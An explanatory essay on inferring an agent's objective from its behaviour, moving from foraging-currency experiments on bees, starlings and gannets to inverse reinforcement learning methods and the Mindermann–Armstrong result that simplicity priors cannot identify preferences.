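The experimenters trained 12 marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution and was full again by the bee's next visit. A sliding cover kept the bee in the air between flowers. These flights averaged about 4 seconds for one bee and 50 seconds for another. Each bee made eight trips, and the analysis used the last four.

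The bees visited fewer flowers when the flights between them were longer. Their loads differed significantly from the predictions of the net-rate model (t = 8.54, P < 0.001), but not from those of the efficiency model (t = 0.43, P > 0.1).

With 12 bees, the lack of a significant difference is only weak support for the efficiency model. The test also compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The best-fitting line is 8.3 + 0.66N*, where N* is the number of flowers the efficiency model predicts. The line gives about 35 flowers when the model predicts 40, and about 18 when it predicts 15. The bees therefore seem to have adjusted their loads less than the model predicts. The case against the net-rate model is much stronger, because that model predicted nearly full crops in almost every condition.

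Schmid-Hempel and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on their assumptions. They doubled and halved each metabolic rate, and the efficiency model still fitted better. Leaving the bee's time in the hive out of the cycle improved the net-rate model's predictions, but the efficiency model still fitted significantly better (P = 0.01). They had included that time because foragers in the hive mostly unload, pass on information and beg for food before they fly out again. *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel, 1986), a companion study, extended the work to different travel times.

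Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggest that bees maximise efficiency because a worker can do only so much flying before its flight metabolism deteriorates. The two trips above show how such a limit changes the best choice. A bee with 3,000 seconds to forage can make 60 A trips, for a net 4,800 J, or 100 B trips, for 6,000 J. A bee that can use only 1,200 J before it wears out can make 60 A trips, again for 4,800 J, or 30 B trips, for 1,800 J. B is therefore better for the bee limited by time and A for the bee limited by energy use, although both are maximising the total energy they bring home.

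The experiment may therefore have identified a constraint as much as a currency. "The bee maximises efficiency" and "the bee maximises its lifetime deliveries on a fixed energy budget" predict the same choice between these trips. Biologists could test the second claim by checking whether bees that carry heavier loads die sooner.

Others have questioned the physiology behind the efficiency hypothesis. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees carrying the same weight in the crop used more energy when the reward rate was higher. At low reward rates, their energy use did not rise during a visit. The paper concludes that the hypothesis loses support because carried weight does not determine how much energy foraging uses.

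This objection is serious because the efficiency model predicts the smallest loads when the flowers are far apart, which is also when the reward rate is lowest. If carrying a fuller crop uses no extra energy under those conditions, efficiency doesn't explain why the bees left early. One alternative explanation, which Núñez proposed in 1982, is that bees return early to exchange information about other food sources.

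### Bumble bees that fit both currencies

Biologists had concluded that bumble bees maximise their net rate. In *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, Charlton and Houston (2010) revisited four studies behind this conclusion and calculated how the bees would have behaved if they were maximising efficiency instead.

Best and Bierzychudek studied bees climbing foxgloves, whose upper flowers hold less nectar. The net-rate model predicted that a bee should leave after the fourth flower, or after the fifth with other plausible parameter values. On average, the bees left after flower 4.55. Efficiency predicts leaving after the fifth flower, or anywhere from the fourth to the sixth, depending on how often the bee finds full flowers.

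Hodges studied when bees leave a larkspur plant. A bee that maximises its net rate should leave if its first flower has less than 0.25 microlitres of nectar, while one that maximises efficiency should leave below 0.19 microlitres. Hodges filled the first flowers with 0, 0.5 or 1.5 microlitres. More bees stayed when there was nectar, but both currencies predict this because none of his volumes lay between the two thresholds.

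The other two studies were by Pyke. In one, he predicted that bees would move between patches of two plant species until both gave the same net rate. The rates differed by 0.02 in 1977 and 0.17 in 1978, and neither difference was significant. If bees maximise efficiency instead, the efficiencies should be equal, but they differed by 0.04 in 1977 and 0.48 in 1978. These larger differences are not evidence against efficiency, because the two currencies have different units and Pyke's published data did not allow Charlton and Houston to test the 1978 difference in efficiency for significance.

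Pyke's other study compared rules for moving between the flowers of a monkshood plant. The bees' own sequences gave a net rate of 0.107 and an efficiency of 11.7, while always flying to the nearest flower, even one just visited, gave 0.103 and 11.3. But four of the rules matched the bees on both measures and on gross rate, which ignores energy use. The three measures had to rank the rules in the same order because the rate of energy use was 0.010 under every rule. Net rate is gross rate minus that number, and efficiency is gross rate divided by it.

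A standard textbook by Stephens and Krebs had cited all four studies as examples of net-rate maximisation. Charlton and Houston found no fault with the observations, and the original researchers had not set out to compare these currencies. The studies are still evidence against some alternatives, such as choosing flowers at random, but they cannot distinguish net rate from efficiency.

Charlton and Houston suggest changing the energy content of the food, which generally changes what an animal should do if it maximises net rate, but not if it maximises efficiency. In the two-trip example, suppose the experimenter dilutes the nectar so that each trip gains 50 J instead of 100 J. The net rates are now 0.6 J/s for A and 0.33 J/s for B, so an animal that maximises net rate should switch from B to A. An animal that maximises efficiency should choose A both before and after the dilution. This test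 needs less precise measurements than the honeybee experiment, because the experimenter looks for a switch rather than a particular value. However, an animal that always takes trip A out of habit would also look like an efficiency maximiser.

### Starlings that walk or fly

An animal's choice between two trips gives only an inequality, but the point at which it is indifferent between them gives an equation. *To walk or to fly?* (Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik, 2001) used this method with starlings. The birds could get food by flying, which was fast but used a lot of energy, or by walking, which was slow but used little. For each of 11 amounts of flying per reward, the experimenters adjusted the amount of walking until the birds showed no preference.

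They compared these indifference points with the predictions of gross rate, net rate and efficiency. To see how far apart the predictions can be, suppose a reward is worth 100 J, flying for it takes 10 seconds at 4 J/s, and walking costs 1 J/s. The bird should be indifferent when walking takes:

- 10 seconds, if it maximises its gross rate, because both options then take the same time;
- about 14 seconds, if it maximises its net rate, because both options then yield a net 6 J/s;
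- 40 seconds, if it maximises efficiency, because both options then cost 40 J.

The starlings' choices supported net rate in both the direction and the size of their indifference points. Repeating the measurement with 11 different amounts of required flight makes this better evidence than a single match, because an error in one assumed metabolic rate would be unlikely to produce a match at all 11.

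However, none of the three currencies explained how long the birds foraged. The birds foraged for only part of the available time, although foraging longer would have brought in more energy. Bautista and colleagues suggest that the danger from predators may differ between resting and foraging but be similar for walking and flying. Danger would then affect whether a starling forages, but not whether it walks or flies when it does. If so, net rate is the right currency for the choice between walking and flying, but only part of the objective when the bird decides whether to forage.

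Wild birds provide similar evidence. *Test of theory of foraging mode* reports that goldcrests hover for their prey, which takes a lot of energy but yields a lot of food, when food is abundant, and use less energetic methods when it is scarce. A bird that maximises its net rate should switch in this way, just as it should switch trips when the nectar is diluted. A bird that maximises efficiency should not switch if abundance raises the yield of both methods in the same proportion, but that condition may not hold in a forest. The goldcrests also foraged all day in winter and hardly rested, which suggests they were short of time.

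### The gannet's second egg

When a prediction fails, the currency may be wrong, the constraints may be wrong, or the animal may be adapted to an environment that has since changed. The northern gannet, for example, is a seabird that lays one egg a year. The ornithologist David Lack had proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. In the 1960s, Bryan Nelson put a second egg in gannets' nests, and many pairs raised both chicks. By the simplest version of Lack's hypothesis, gannets should lay two eggs.

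One response is to change the currency from chicks raised this year to lifetime output. A gannet pair that raises two chicks may be less likely to survive or breed next year, and the twins may leave the nest lighter and die sooner than single chicks. To test this, researchers would have to follow parents and young for several years.

Another response is to change the assumed constraints. The experimenter supplied the second egg, so the parents did not have to produce it. Hutchinson and McNamara (2000), in *Ways to test stochastic dynamic programming models empirically*, warn against treating an added egg as equivalent to a laid one, because laying also affects the mother's energy reserves. An experimenter could measure the effect of laying an extra egg by removing a gannet's egg so that she lays a replacement, then comparing her later condition and breeding with those of other females.

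The remaining possibility is that food has recently become more plentiful and gannets still lay the number of eggs that was best when food was scarcer. If so, pairs with two chicks should do badly in poor years or at colonies with less fish, and any inherited tendency to lay two eggs should be spreading.

Maynard Smith asked for new evidence whenever a biologist revises a failed model, and the three revisions here each need different evidence. All three revisions could be partly true, so evidence for one would not rule out the others.

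### Rules that suit another environment

An experiment can create the same problem as a natural change in food supply, because the animal may still follow a rule suited to its past environment. Mason and Cooper's mink came from stock bred in captivity for more than seventy generations and had lived on farms since birth, yet they worked to reach swimming water.

Hutchinson and McNamara show how much this can matter with a model of a male bird that divides its day between singing for a mate and looking for food. The bird needs enough energy to survive the night, and after a mild night it has some left over for singing at dawn. They simulated one unusually cold night, followed by a normal one. The simulated birds have the same objective, but they make different assumptions about the weather:

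| What the bird's rule assumes | Singing at dawn before the cold night | Singing at dawn after it | Energy reserves that evening | Singing at dawn after the next, normal night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights are always normal | 59% | 7% | 368 | 59% |
| Every night will be like the last | 59% | 7% | 405 | 97% |
| Cold nights are rare but tend to recur | 75% | 15% | 403 | 96% |

A bird whose rule assumes normal nights feeds as usual after the cold night. If its rule assumes the cold will continue, it builds up larger reserves, so it has more left after the next, milder night and sings more at dawn. An observer who expected the birds to ignore one cold night, and then saw 97% of them singing, might conclude that they valued attracting a mate more than the model assumed.

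Sometimes even the direction of the best response depends on what the animal expects. Hutchinson and McNamara cite a model in which animals face more risk from predators when they feed more intensively. When food becomes more plentiful, the animal should feed more intensively if the improvement is temporary, to take advantage while it lasts, but less intensively if it is permanent, because it can get enough at lower risk. Both responses can therefore serve the same objective, and an experimenter can't rule that objective out without knowing how long the animal expects the change to last.

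Robins may have taken a temporary increase in food as a lasting one. Thomas gave them extra food for four to seven hours on a single day, intending to raise their reserves without changing the rule they followed. The robins sang more that evening and the next morning. Hutchinson and McNamara's model explains the extra morning song most easily if the robins took the food as a sign that there would be plenty the next day.

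Hutchinson and McNamara recommend calculating separate predictions for animals that have adjusted their rule and animals that haven't. Experimenters can also make a change too short and slight for the animal to adjust to, or continue it until behaviour stops changing from day to day. They admit that neither short nor long changes are foolproof. The robins are evidence against relying on short changes, and long ones can fail because many captive vertebrates keep watching for predators however long they have been safe. In the honeybee experiment, using only the last four of eight trips gave the bees some time to adjust, but doesn't show that they had finished.

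### Inverse reinforcement learning from animal movement

Since 2018, several groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to recorded animal movements. These methods estimate a reward or value for each state from the movements, instead of comparing a few named currencies.

Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied roundworms moving across a surface that was warmer at one end. They defined a worm's state as the temperature it experienced and how fast that temperature was changing. Well-fed worms behaved as if both mattered, and they either headed for a particular temperature or moved along a line of constant temperature. Starved worms avoided the temperature at which they had grown up and behaved as if only the temperature itself mattered. An ecologist might not have thought to include the rate of change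 in a currency, so the method can suggest hypotheses as well as test them.

The same year, Hirakawa and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to fill gaps in the GPS tracks of streaked shearwaters, a kind of seabird. Any reward that produces the right routes can fill the gaps, so success doesn't show which reward the birds have.

More recent methods let the reward change over time. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models the behaviour of mice in a maze using a few maps of rewarding places, where each map's importance varies over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke and colleagues, 2025) divides long recordings into periods with different rewards and lets the reward depend on what the animal did recently. Ke and colleagues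 report that including this history improves the fit to mouse behaviour.

These methods can analyse long sequences of natural behaviour that would be hard to reduce to a choice between two trips. But they rely on most of the assumptions behind the identifiability results, including the choice of states, the dynamics and, usually, soft-optimal behaviour. The roundworm method also needs a baseline for how a worm would move if it had no preference. If the baseline is wrong, a quirk of the worm's locomotion can look like a preference.

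A GPS track shows where an animal went, but not how hungry it was. Hutchinson and McNamara describe a version of their model in which each bird follows a consistent rule that depends on its reserves. It sings for most of one day and rebuilds its reserves the next. Each day about half the population sings, though not the same half. If a researcher pools the birds and ignores their reserves, the birds look almost indifferent between singing and feeding.

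Letting the reward switch can hide the same omission. A thirsty mouse may go to the water, drink and then explore the maze. It could have one reward for water followed by another for exploring, or a single objective in which water is worth less after it has drunk. An experimenter could test this by letting the mouse drink before it enters the maze. If thirst is part of the state, the mouse should explore straight away, but a model with an unexplained switch between rewards doesn't predict this.

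To compare net rate with efficiency, the researcher also has to include time and energy use as separate parts of the reward. Neither currency is a sum of rewards, but within one environment each leads to the same choices as a suitable sum. In the two-trip example, if each second counts as a loss of 2 J, in addition to the energy spent, trip A totals −20 J and trip B totals 0 J, so the animal chooses B, as a net-rate maximiser would. If time is not counted but each joule spent counts as 5 J, A totals 0 J and B totals −100 J, so the animal chooses A, as an efficiency maximiser would.

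These costs depend on the environment, however. The 2 J per second is the best net rate available from the two trips. If richer trips became available, an animal maximising its net rate would behave as if each second cost more. A researcher who estimates the cost of time in one habitat and uses it unchanged in another assumes that the cost is fixed, much as it is for the bird in the patch example that subtracts four units a minute. To test that assumption, the researcher would have to estimate the cost in both habitats and see whether it rises with the net rate available.

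## Can a preference for simple objectives pick out the right one?

A preference for simple objectives picks out the right one only if that objective is simple in the sense the observer has chosen. If two objectives predict the same behaviour, watching more of that behaviour cannot show which is right. The observer needs other evidence, such as what the agent does in a new environment.

Biologists experimenting on animals usually compare a few currencies they already have reason to consider. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods start from a much larger set of rewards and need a rule for choosing among those that fit the observed behaviour. To judge these rules, we will assume the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour and is unsure only of the reward.

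### Large margins and small rewards

Ng and Russell's rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* favours small rewards as well as a large margin between the observed policy and the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the observer subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which tends to leave only a few states with a non-zero reward. In the version in Brown University's lecture slides (2024), the observer also has to cap the rewards, because multiplying them all by ten would otherwise multiply the margin by ten.

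Take the bird that always flies to the patch and stays there, and suppose its reward depends only on where it is. The margin in each place is R(patch) − R(nest). With rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight w, the observer maximises

2[R(patch) − R(nest)] − w[|R(patch)| + |R(nest)|].

If w is below 2, the rule still picks a reward of 1 for the patch and −1 for the nest. If w is above 2, it picks zero for both, which is the constant reward again. A bird's true reward could easily be 1 in the patch and zero at the nest, but no value of w singles out that reward. The rule gives the observer a definite answer, but there is no general reason to expect an animal's best option to be much better than its next best.

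### A distribution over rewards

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir argue that behaviour usually contains too little information to justify choosing a single objective. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state where its best action leads back to that state 40% of the time and to each of two other states 30% of the time. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain this behaviour.

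Their method therefore returns a probability for every reward. The observer starts with a prior, which gives each reward a probability before any data, and then raises the probability of rewards that predict the observed actions well. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems:

- A uniform prior treats all rewards up to some maximum size as equally likely.
- A Gaussian or Laplacian prior makes large rewards unlikely, which suits problems where most states hardly matter.
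- A Beta prior puts most of the probability near the two extremes, which suits tasks with a few goal states.
- An Ising prior can make similar states likely to have similar rewards. In an adventure game, for example, it no longer matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

For the bird, these priors differ in how strongly they favour the presence reward (1 for a minute in the patch, −0.1 for a flight) over the arrival reward (0.9 for flying to the patch, −2.1 for leaving it). A uniform prior gives them equal weight. A Laplacian prior proportional to e^(−|r|) for each entry favours the presence reward by about 6 to 1, because the absolute values of its entries add up to 1.2, compared with 3 for the arrival reward. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 favours it by about 8 to 1.

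Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, if the agent is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy. An observer who uses the margin rule therefore acts as if they held a particular belief about rewards.

In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir found that their method with a uniform prior came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's. They had drawn the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution, so the result shows which method works better on rewards of that kind, not what kind of rewards animals have.

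### Odds that never change

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard formula for the updated probability of a reward r after data D:

p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D).

Dividing the formula for one reward by the formula for another removes p(D), which leaves

new odds = prior odds × p(D | r₁)/p(D | r₂).

The presence and arrival rewards give every choice in the open aviary the same probability, so the last ratio is exactly 1. If the observer starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the arrival reward, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after ten million choices. If these are the only two candidates, the observer can report 99.9% confidence in the arrival reward after years of watching, but all of that confidence comes from the starting odds.

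Prior odds matter much less when the rewards predict different behaviour. Suppose the bird's true reward is the presence reward, and the observer starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a rival that subtracts 0.5 for each flight instead of 0.1. A soft-optimal bird stays in the patch 81% of the time under the true reward and 88% under the rival. On average, the observer needs to see about 420 choices in the patch to bring the odds to even.

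*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general proof that, as data accumulate, almost all of the probability moves close to the set of rewards equivalent to the true one. The data do not determine how the probability is divided within that set.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can change the probability of that theory relative to general relativity, but a physicist can make the same predictions with either. The choice between possible preferences matters to anyone who wants to act on them, such as the keeper deciding where to release the bird.

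Prior odds can still have good evidence behind them. If biologists had tested a thousand birds of the same species in other environments and found that nearly all had the presence reward, an observer could reasonably expect the next bird to have it too. Prior odds based only on a formula's length have no such evidence behind them.

### What maximum entropy settles

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning mainly resolves an ambiguity about behaviour, though it is sometimes described as resolving the ambiguity about the reward. It usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had used the same assumption to train a learner that performs nearly as well as an expert, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. A bird and a machine that both average 40 minutes in the patch and three flights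 get the same total reward on average, whatever the weights on minutes and flights.

But many patterns of behaviour have the same average feature counts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the pattern with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference between paths beyond what the counts require. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its total reward.

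Suppose there are three equally good routes across a town, and two of them share their first road. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses one road at a time gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. If drivers take each route a third of the time, the maximum-entropy model implies that the routes are equally good, while the road-by-road model implies that the separate route is worse than the other two by log 2, or about 0.69.

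Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the features' weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. The predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The new trips had different destinations, and the result is good evidence that the features help to predict routes.

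Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the exact weights an ill-posed problem. Every stretch of road has both a road type and a speed category, so a route's miles add up to the same total whether they are counted by type or by speed. Adding 1 to the cost per mile of every road type and subtracting 1 from the cost per mile of every speed category therefore doesn't change the cost of any route. If the road-type costs were 1 for an interstate mile and 3 for a local mile, they would now be 2 and 4, so a local mile would go from three times as costly as an interstate mile to twice as costly. The training procedure favours small weights, which can select one set, but both sets fit the routes equally well.

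### Simple in which language?

The number of non-zero entries is a natural measure of a reward's simplicity. When rewards are listed move by move, the arrival reward has two non-zero entries and the presence reward has three (1 for staying in the patch and −0.1 for a flight in each direction). A preference for fewer non-zero entries therefore selects against the presence reward. The observer can choose two values freely, so they can set any two of the four entries to zero. This gives six rewards with only two non-zero entries that fit the bird's percentages exactly.

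Now suppose the observer adds a feature for net energy, which counts 1 for a minute of feeding and −0.1 for a flight. The presence reward is now net energy with a weight of 1, so it takes one number, while the arrival reward still takes two. If each extra number makes a reward ten times less probable, the observer favours the arrival reward by 10 to 1 without this feature and the presence reward by 10 to 1 with it.

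The observer could defend the second language by pointing out that birds' bodies store and use energy. That is a good reason, but it comes from physiology, and the bird's choices in the aviary don't add to it.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) has to make a similar choice. It lets the reward depend on the agent's history, which a small machine tracks using several internal states. It first uses a uniform prior, then favours machines in which most transitions earn nothing and leave the internal state unchanged, which proved useful. Under this preference, a reward for every visit to water counts as simpler than a reward for every third visit, which needs a machine that counts to three. If the language already had a feature for "third visit", both rewards would be equally short to describe.

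Which objective is simplest can depend on the language used to describe it. A well-known reply is that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can translate one language into the other. Enough evidence can outweigh a fixed difference, but only between explanations that predict different data. Equivalent rewards predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it can't change the odds between them. If each extra binary digit halves the prior probability, a difference of ten digits between two such rewards gives permanent odds of 1,024 to 1.

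### Few changes and few features

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply two kinds of simplicity to rewards that can change over time. For example, an animal might explore, become thirsty and head for water, then go home. Their agent is soft-optimal with λ = 1 and has T steps in total. For any choice of values ν_t(s), with ν_T = 0 at the end, the matching reward at step t is

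r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)].

This is the earlier formula with a separate value function for each step. Shehab and colleagues use a test world with 25 squares, five actions and 50 steps, so there are 6,250 rewards to find and 1,250 values that the observer can choose freely. They choose the values that minimise some measure of the reward's complexity.

The first measure is the number of times the reward changes. An efficient algorithm can minimise it, although problems of this type are often too hard to solve exactly. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. Taking the longest possible period each time never forces an extra change at earlier steps, because adding the same potential shaping throughout an earlier period can make its values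 match those at the start of the next one.

Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the fewest changes that fit the policy. It recovers the true reward only if that reward has fewer changes than any other reward that fits the policy. If an animal's reward changes only by potential shaping, its behaviour stays the same and the algorithm detects no change.

To test the algorithm, they simulated ten agents whose rewards each changed five times. They scored the estimated timing of the changes with an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random guesses:

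| Data | Timing score | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 trajectories | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 0.39 | 1.1 |

Even 200,000 trajectories contain ten million choices, far more than anyone could record from a wild animal. With less data, the algorithm accepts policies within a wider margin of error, so a reward with fewer changes can fit. An ecologist who ran the algorithm on a small data set might conclude that an animal had one steady objective when it had several. The score also measures only how well the algorithm identifies the times when the reward changed, so a perfect score doesn't show that it found the right rewards.

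The second measure is the number of features needed to build the reward at every step, when the observer doesn't know the features in advance. If the rewards form a table with one column for each step, this number is the table's rank, the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the table's singular values instead. This standard approximation makes the problem solvable but doesn't always give the lowest rank.

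In Shehab and colleagues' test, the true reward had two features, being at home and being at the water, with weights that drifted over time. The recovered features looked much like the true ones after the researchers aligned them with the true ones. They had to do this because a low rank doesn't determine which features to use. For example, a reward of 3 at home and 1 at the water can be written as 3 × home + 1 × water or as 2 × (home + water) + 1 × (home − water). Someone studying a real animal would have no true features to align with, so they couldn't tell from the rank whether the animal wants two separate things or two mixtures of them.

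The stronger test was whether the reward would transfer. Shehab and colleagues recovered it in an open grid, then calculated the best policy for it in one grid with barriers and another with squares that were hard to leave. They scored each policy by how well it predicted an agent with the true reward, with scores closer to zero being better:

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
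|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best policy for the recovered reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method with drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy method with one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

In the grid with barriers, the recovered reward closed about 94% of the gap between the old policy and the best one, while both rival methods did worse than keeping the old policy. In the sticky grid, the recovered reward closed about 73% of the gap. A preference for few features can help a great deal when the true reward has few features. Shehab and colleagues built the true reward with two features, so the experiment can't show how often real rewards have so few.

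### Conventions that become assumptions

Choosing one reward over another is sometimes only a choice of label. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, defines a normalisation as a rule that selects one member from each class of equivalent explanations. Such a rule cannot add information, so the model identifies a quantity only if it is the same for every member of the class. For example, a percentage change in temperature depends on where the scale's zero is. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin.

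Fixing the reward of an anchor action in each state is a normalisation of this kind, as Kang argues. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise it by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. One version makes the rewards of all the actions in a state add up to zero. Any such convention fits the soft-optimal bird's behaviour in the open aviary, where it tries to leave the nest 57% of the time and stays in the patch 81% of the time. But suppose the observer uses the resulting reward to predict what the bird will do when the keeper closes the door:

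| Convention | Tries to leave the nest | Stays in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Staying put earns 0 | 71% | 89% |
| Every flight earns −0.1 | 48% | 75% |
| The two rewards in each place add up to 0 | 54% | 79% |

All three conventions give the same answer to questions about the open aviary, such as how much better one policy is than another. But for questions about the closed door, each convention is an assumption about the bird, and at most one of their predictions is right. The convention doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can fit, but it affects predictions about other environments. So Kang's view of it as a normalisation is compatible with Gao's remark that the equivalent convention in economists' dynamic models is "famously *not* free".

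An observer who distrusts all of these conventions could prepare for the worst case instead. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes this approach, in contrast to Bayesian methods that minimise the average loss under a prior. But if rewards can be any size, those that match the observed behaviour predict rates of pushing at the closed door anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The safest prediction is then 50%, which the observer could have made without watching the bird. To do better, the observer has to make another assumption that limits the rewards.

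Some assumptions can be tested without a new environment. Suppose the bird's reward is net energy multiplied by an unknown weight. The bird tried to leave the nest 57% of the time, which fixes the weight at 1, and the model then predicts that it will stay in the patch 81% of the time. If it had tried to leave the nest 67% of the time, the weight would have been 2 and the prediction 96%. In either case, staying in the patch only 70% of the time would refute the assumption. However, if a minute of feeding and a flight have separate weights, the model can fit any pair of percentages in the open aviary, so it isn't tested until the door is closed.

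That test can quickly overturn a strong prior. Suppose the bird has the presence reward, and the observer again starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the arrival reward. If the reward for trying to fly is the same whether or not the bird gets through, about 57 choices at the nest with the door closed bring the odds to even on average. Another 57 make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the presence reward. If the reward can also depend on where the bird ends up, both rewards have versions that predict the same behaviour with the door closed, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the arrival reward.

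## What if the agent's rationality and beliefs are unknown too?

If the observer assumes nothing about how an agent turns its objective into behaviour, the behaviour is compatible with every objective. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, and neither does preferring simple explanations. To narrow down the objective, the observer needs independent knowledge of how the agent plans, what it believes or what its objective is.

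### One policy, several planners

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner accounts for all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the dynamics and the whole policy, so further observation would add no information.

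Take the bird that always flies to the patch and stays there. At least four pairs are compatible with its policy:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Makes the discounted total as large as possible | The presence reward |
| Makes the discounted total as small as possible | The presence reward with every sign reversed |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The copied reward (1 for what the bird does, 0 for anything else) |
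| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |

Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because the planner in the bottom row returns the bird's policy whatever reward it is given. The policy therefore rules out no reward. In the earlier sections the observer knew the planner, so the policy at least narrowed the rewards down to those related by potential shaping.

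The policy is enough to predict what the bird will do, but the choice between these pairs matters to someone who wants to help the bird or correct its mistakes. A keeper who believes the top row should make sure the bird can reach the patch, while one who believes the row below it should keep the bird out.

### Why more environments don't help

When the keeper closes the door, a bird that maximises its total under the presence reward stops pushing, because each push loses 0.1. If the reward's signs are reversed, each push earns 0.1, so a bird that minimises its total also stops pushing. The two birds behave identically under any dynamics, because the policy with the largest total under R always has the smallest total under −R. Two soft-optimal birds also produce the same percentages if the one with reward −R takes lower-value actions more often, by the same formula with the sign reversed.

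A habit can be a fixed rule that specifies a response to every environment, because the observer can treat the environment as part of the state. For example, a bird's rule could be "fly to the patch if the door is open, and stay put if it is closed." A bird following this rule would not keep pushing at the closed door, so closing the door may not reveal the habit.

Amin and Singh, like Cao and colleagues, could identify a reward from varied environments only because they assumed a particular planner. Mindermann and Armstrong compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The same problem arises in calculating how probable a policy is under a given reward, because the observer has to average over planners and so needs a prior probability for each one.

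### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine has to choose a policy on the bird's behalf. Its regret is the discounted total that the best policy would have earned minus the total that its own policy earns. Reversing the signs of the reward reverses the sign of every total, so for any policy,

regret under R + regret under −R = (largest total under R) − (smallest total under R).

The right side is the most that any policy could lose under R. At least one of the two regrets must be half of that or more. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.5, totals can run from −2 to 2, so the largest possible regret is 4. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least 2 under some reward that the bird's behaviour can't rule out.

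Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for a learner that sees a corrupted version of its reward. In one of the three reviews published by the NIPS conference (2018), the reviewer argued that extending the bound to preferences took little work and that the new contribution was the result about simplicity. The bound is also a worst case over all rewards, including very strange ones. An observer who thinks simple explanations are more likely might hope to ignore most of them.

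### The simplicity theorem

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something in a given programming language. Their proof has three steps:

- Take the simplest pair compatible with the policy, and suppose that its program is K bits long.
- Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so this program plus a short instruction produces the policy.
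- A further short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the habit, it is "return this policy whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero." For the copied reward, it is "give 1 for the action in this policy and 0 for any other, and take the action with the highest immediate reward."

If the language can express these extra instructions in at most c bits, the degenerate pairs have length at most K + c, so they are within c bits of the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes at most c bits, so the intended pair and its reversal differ in length by at most c bits.

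Someone could rig the language so that the program for the intended pair is the single digit 0 and every other pair takes millions of digits. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable if c is low enough, but they leave "low enough" to intuition.

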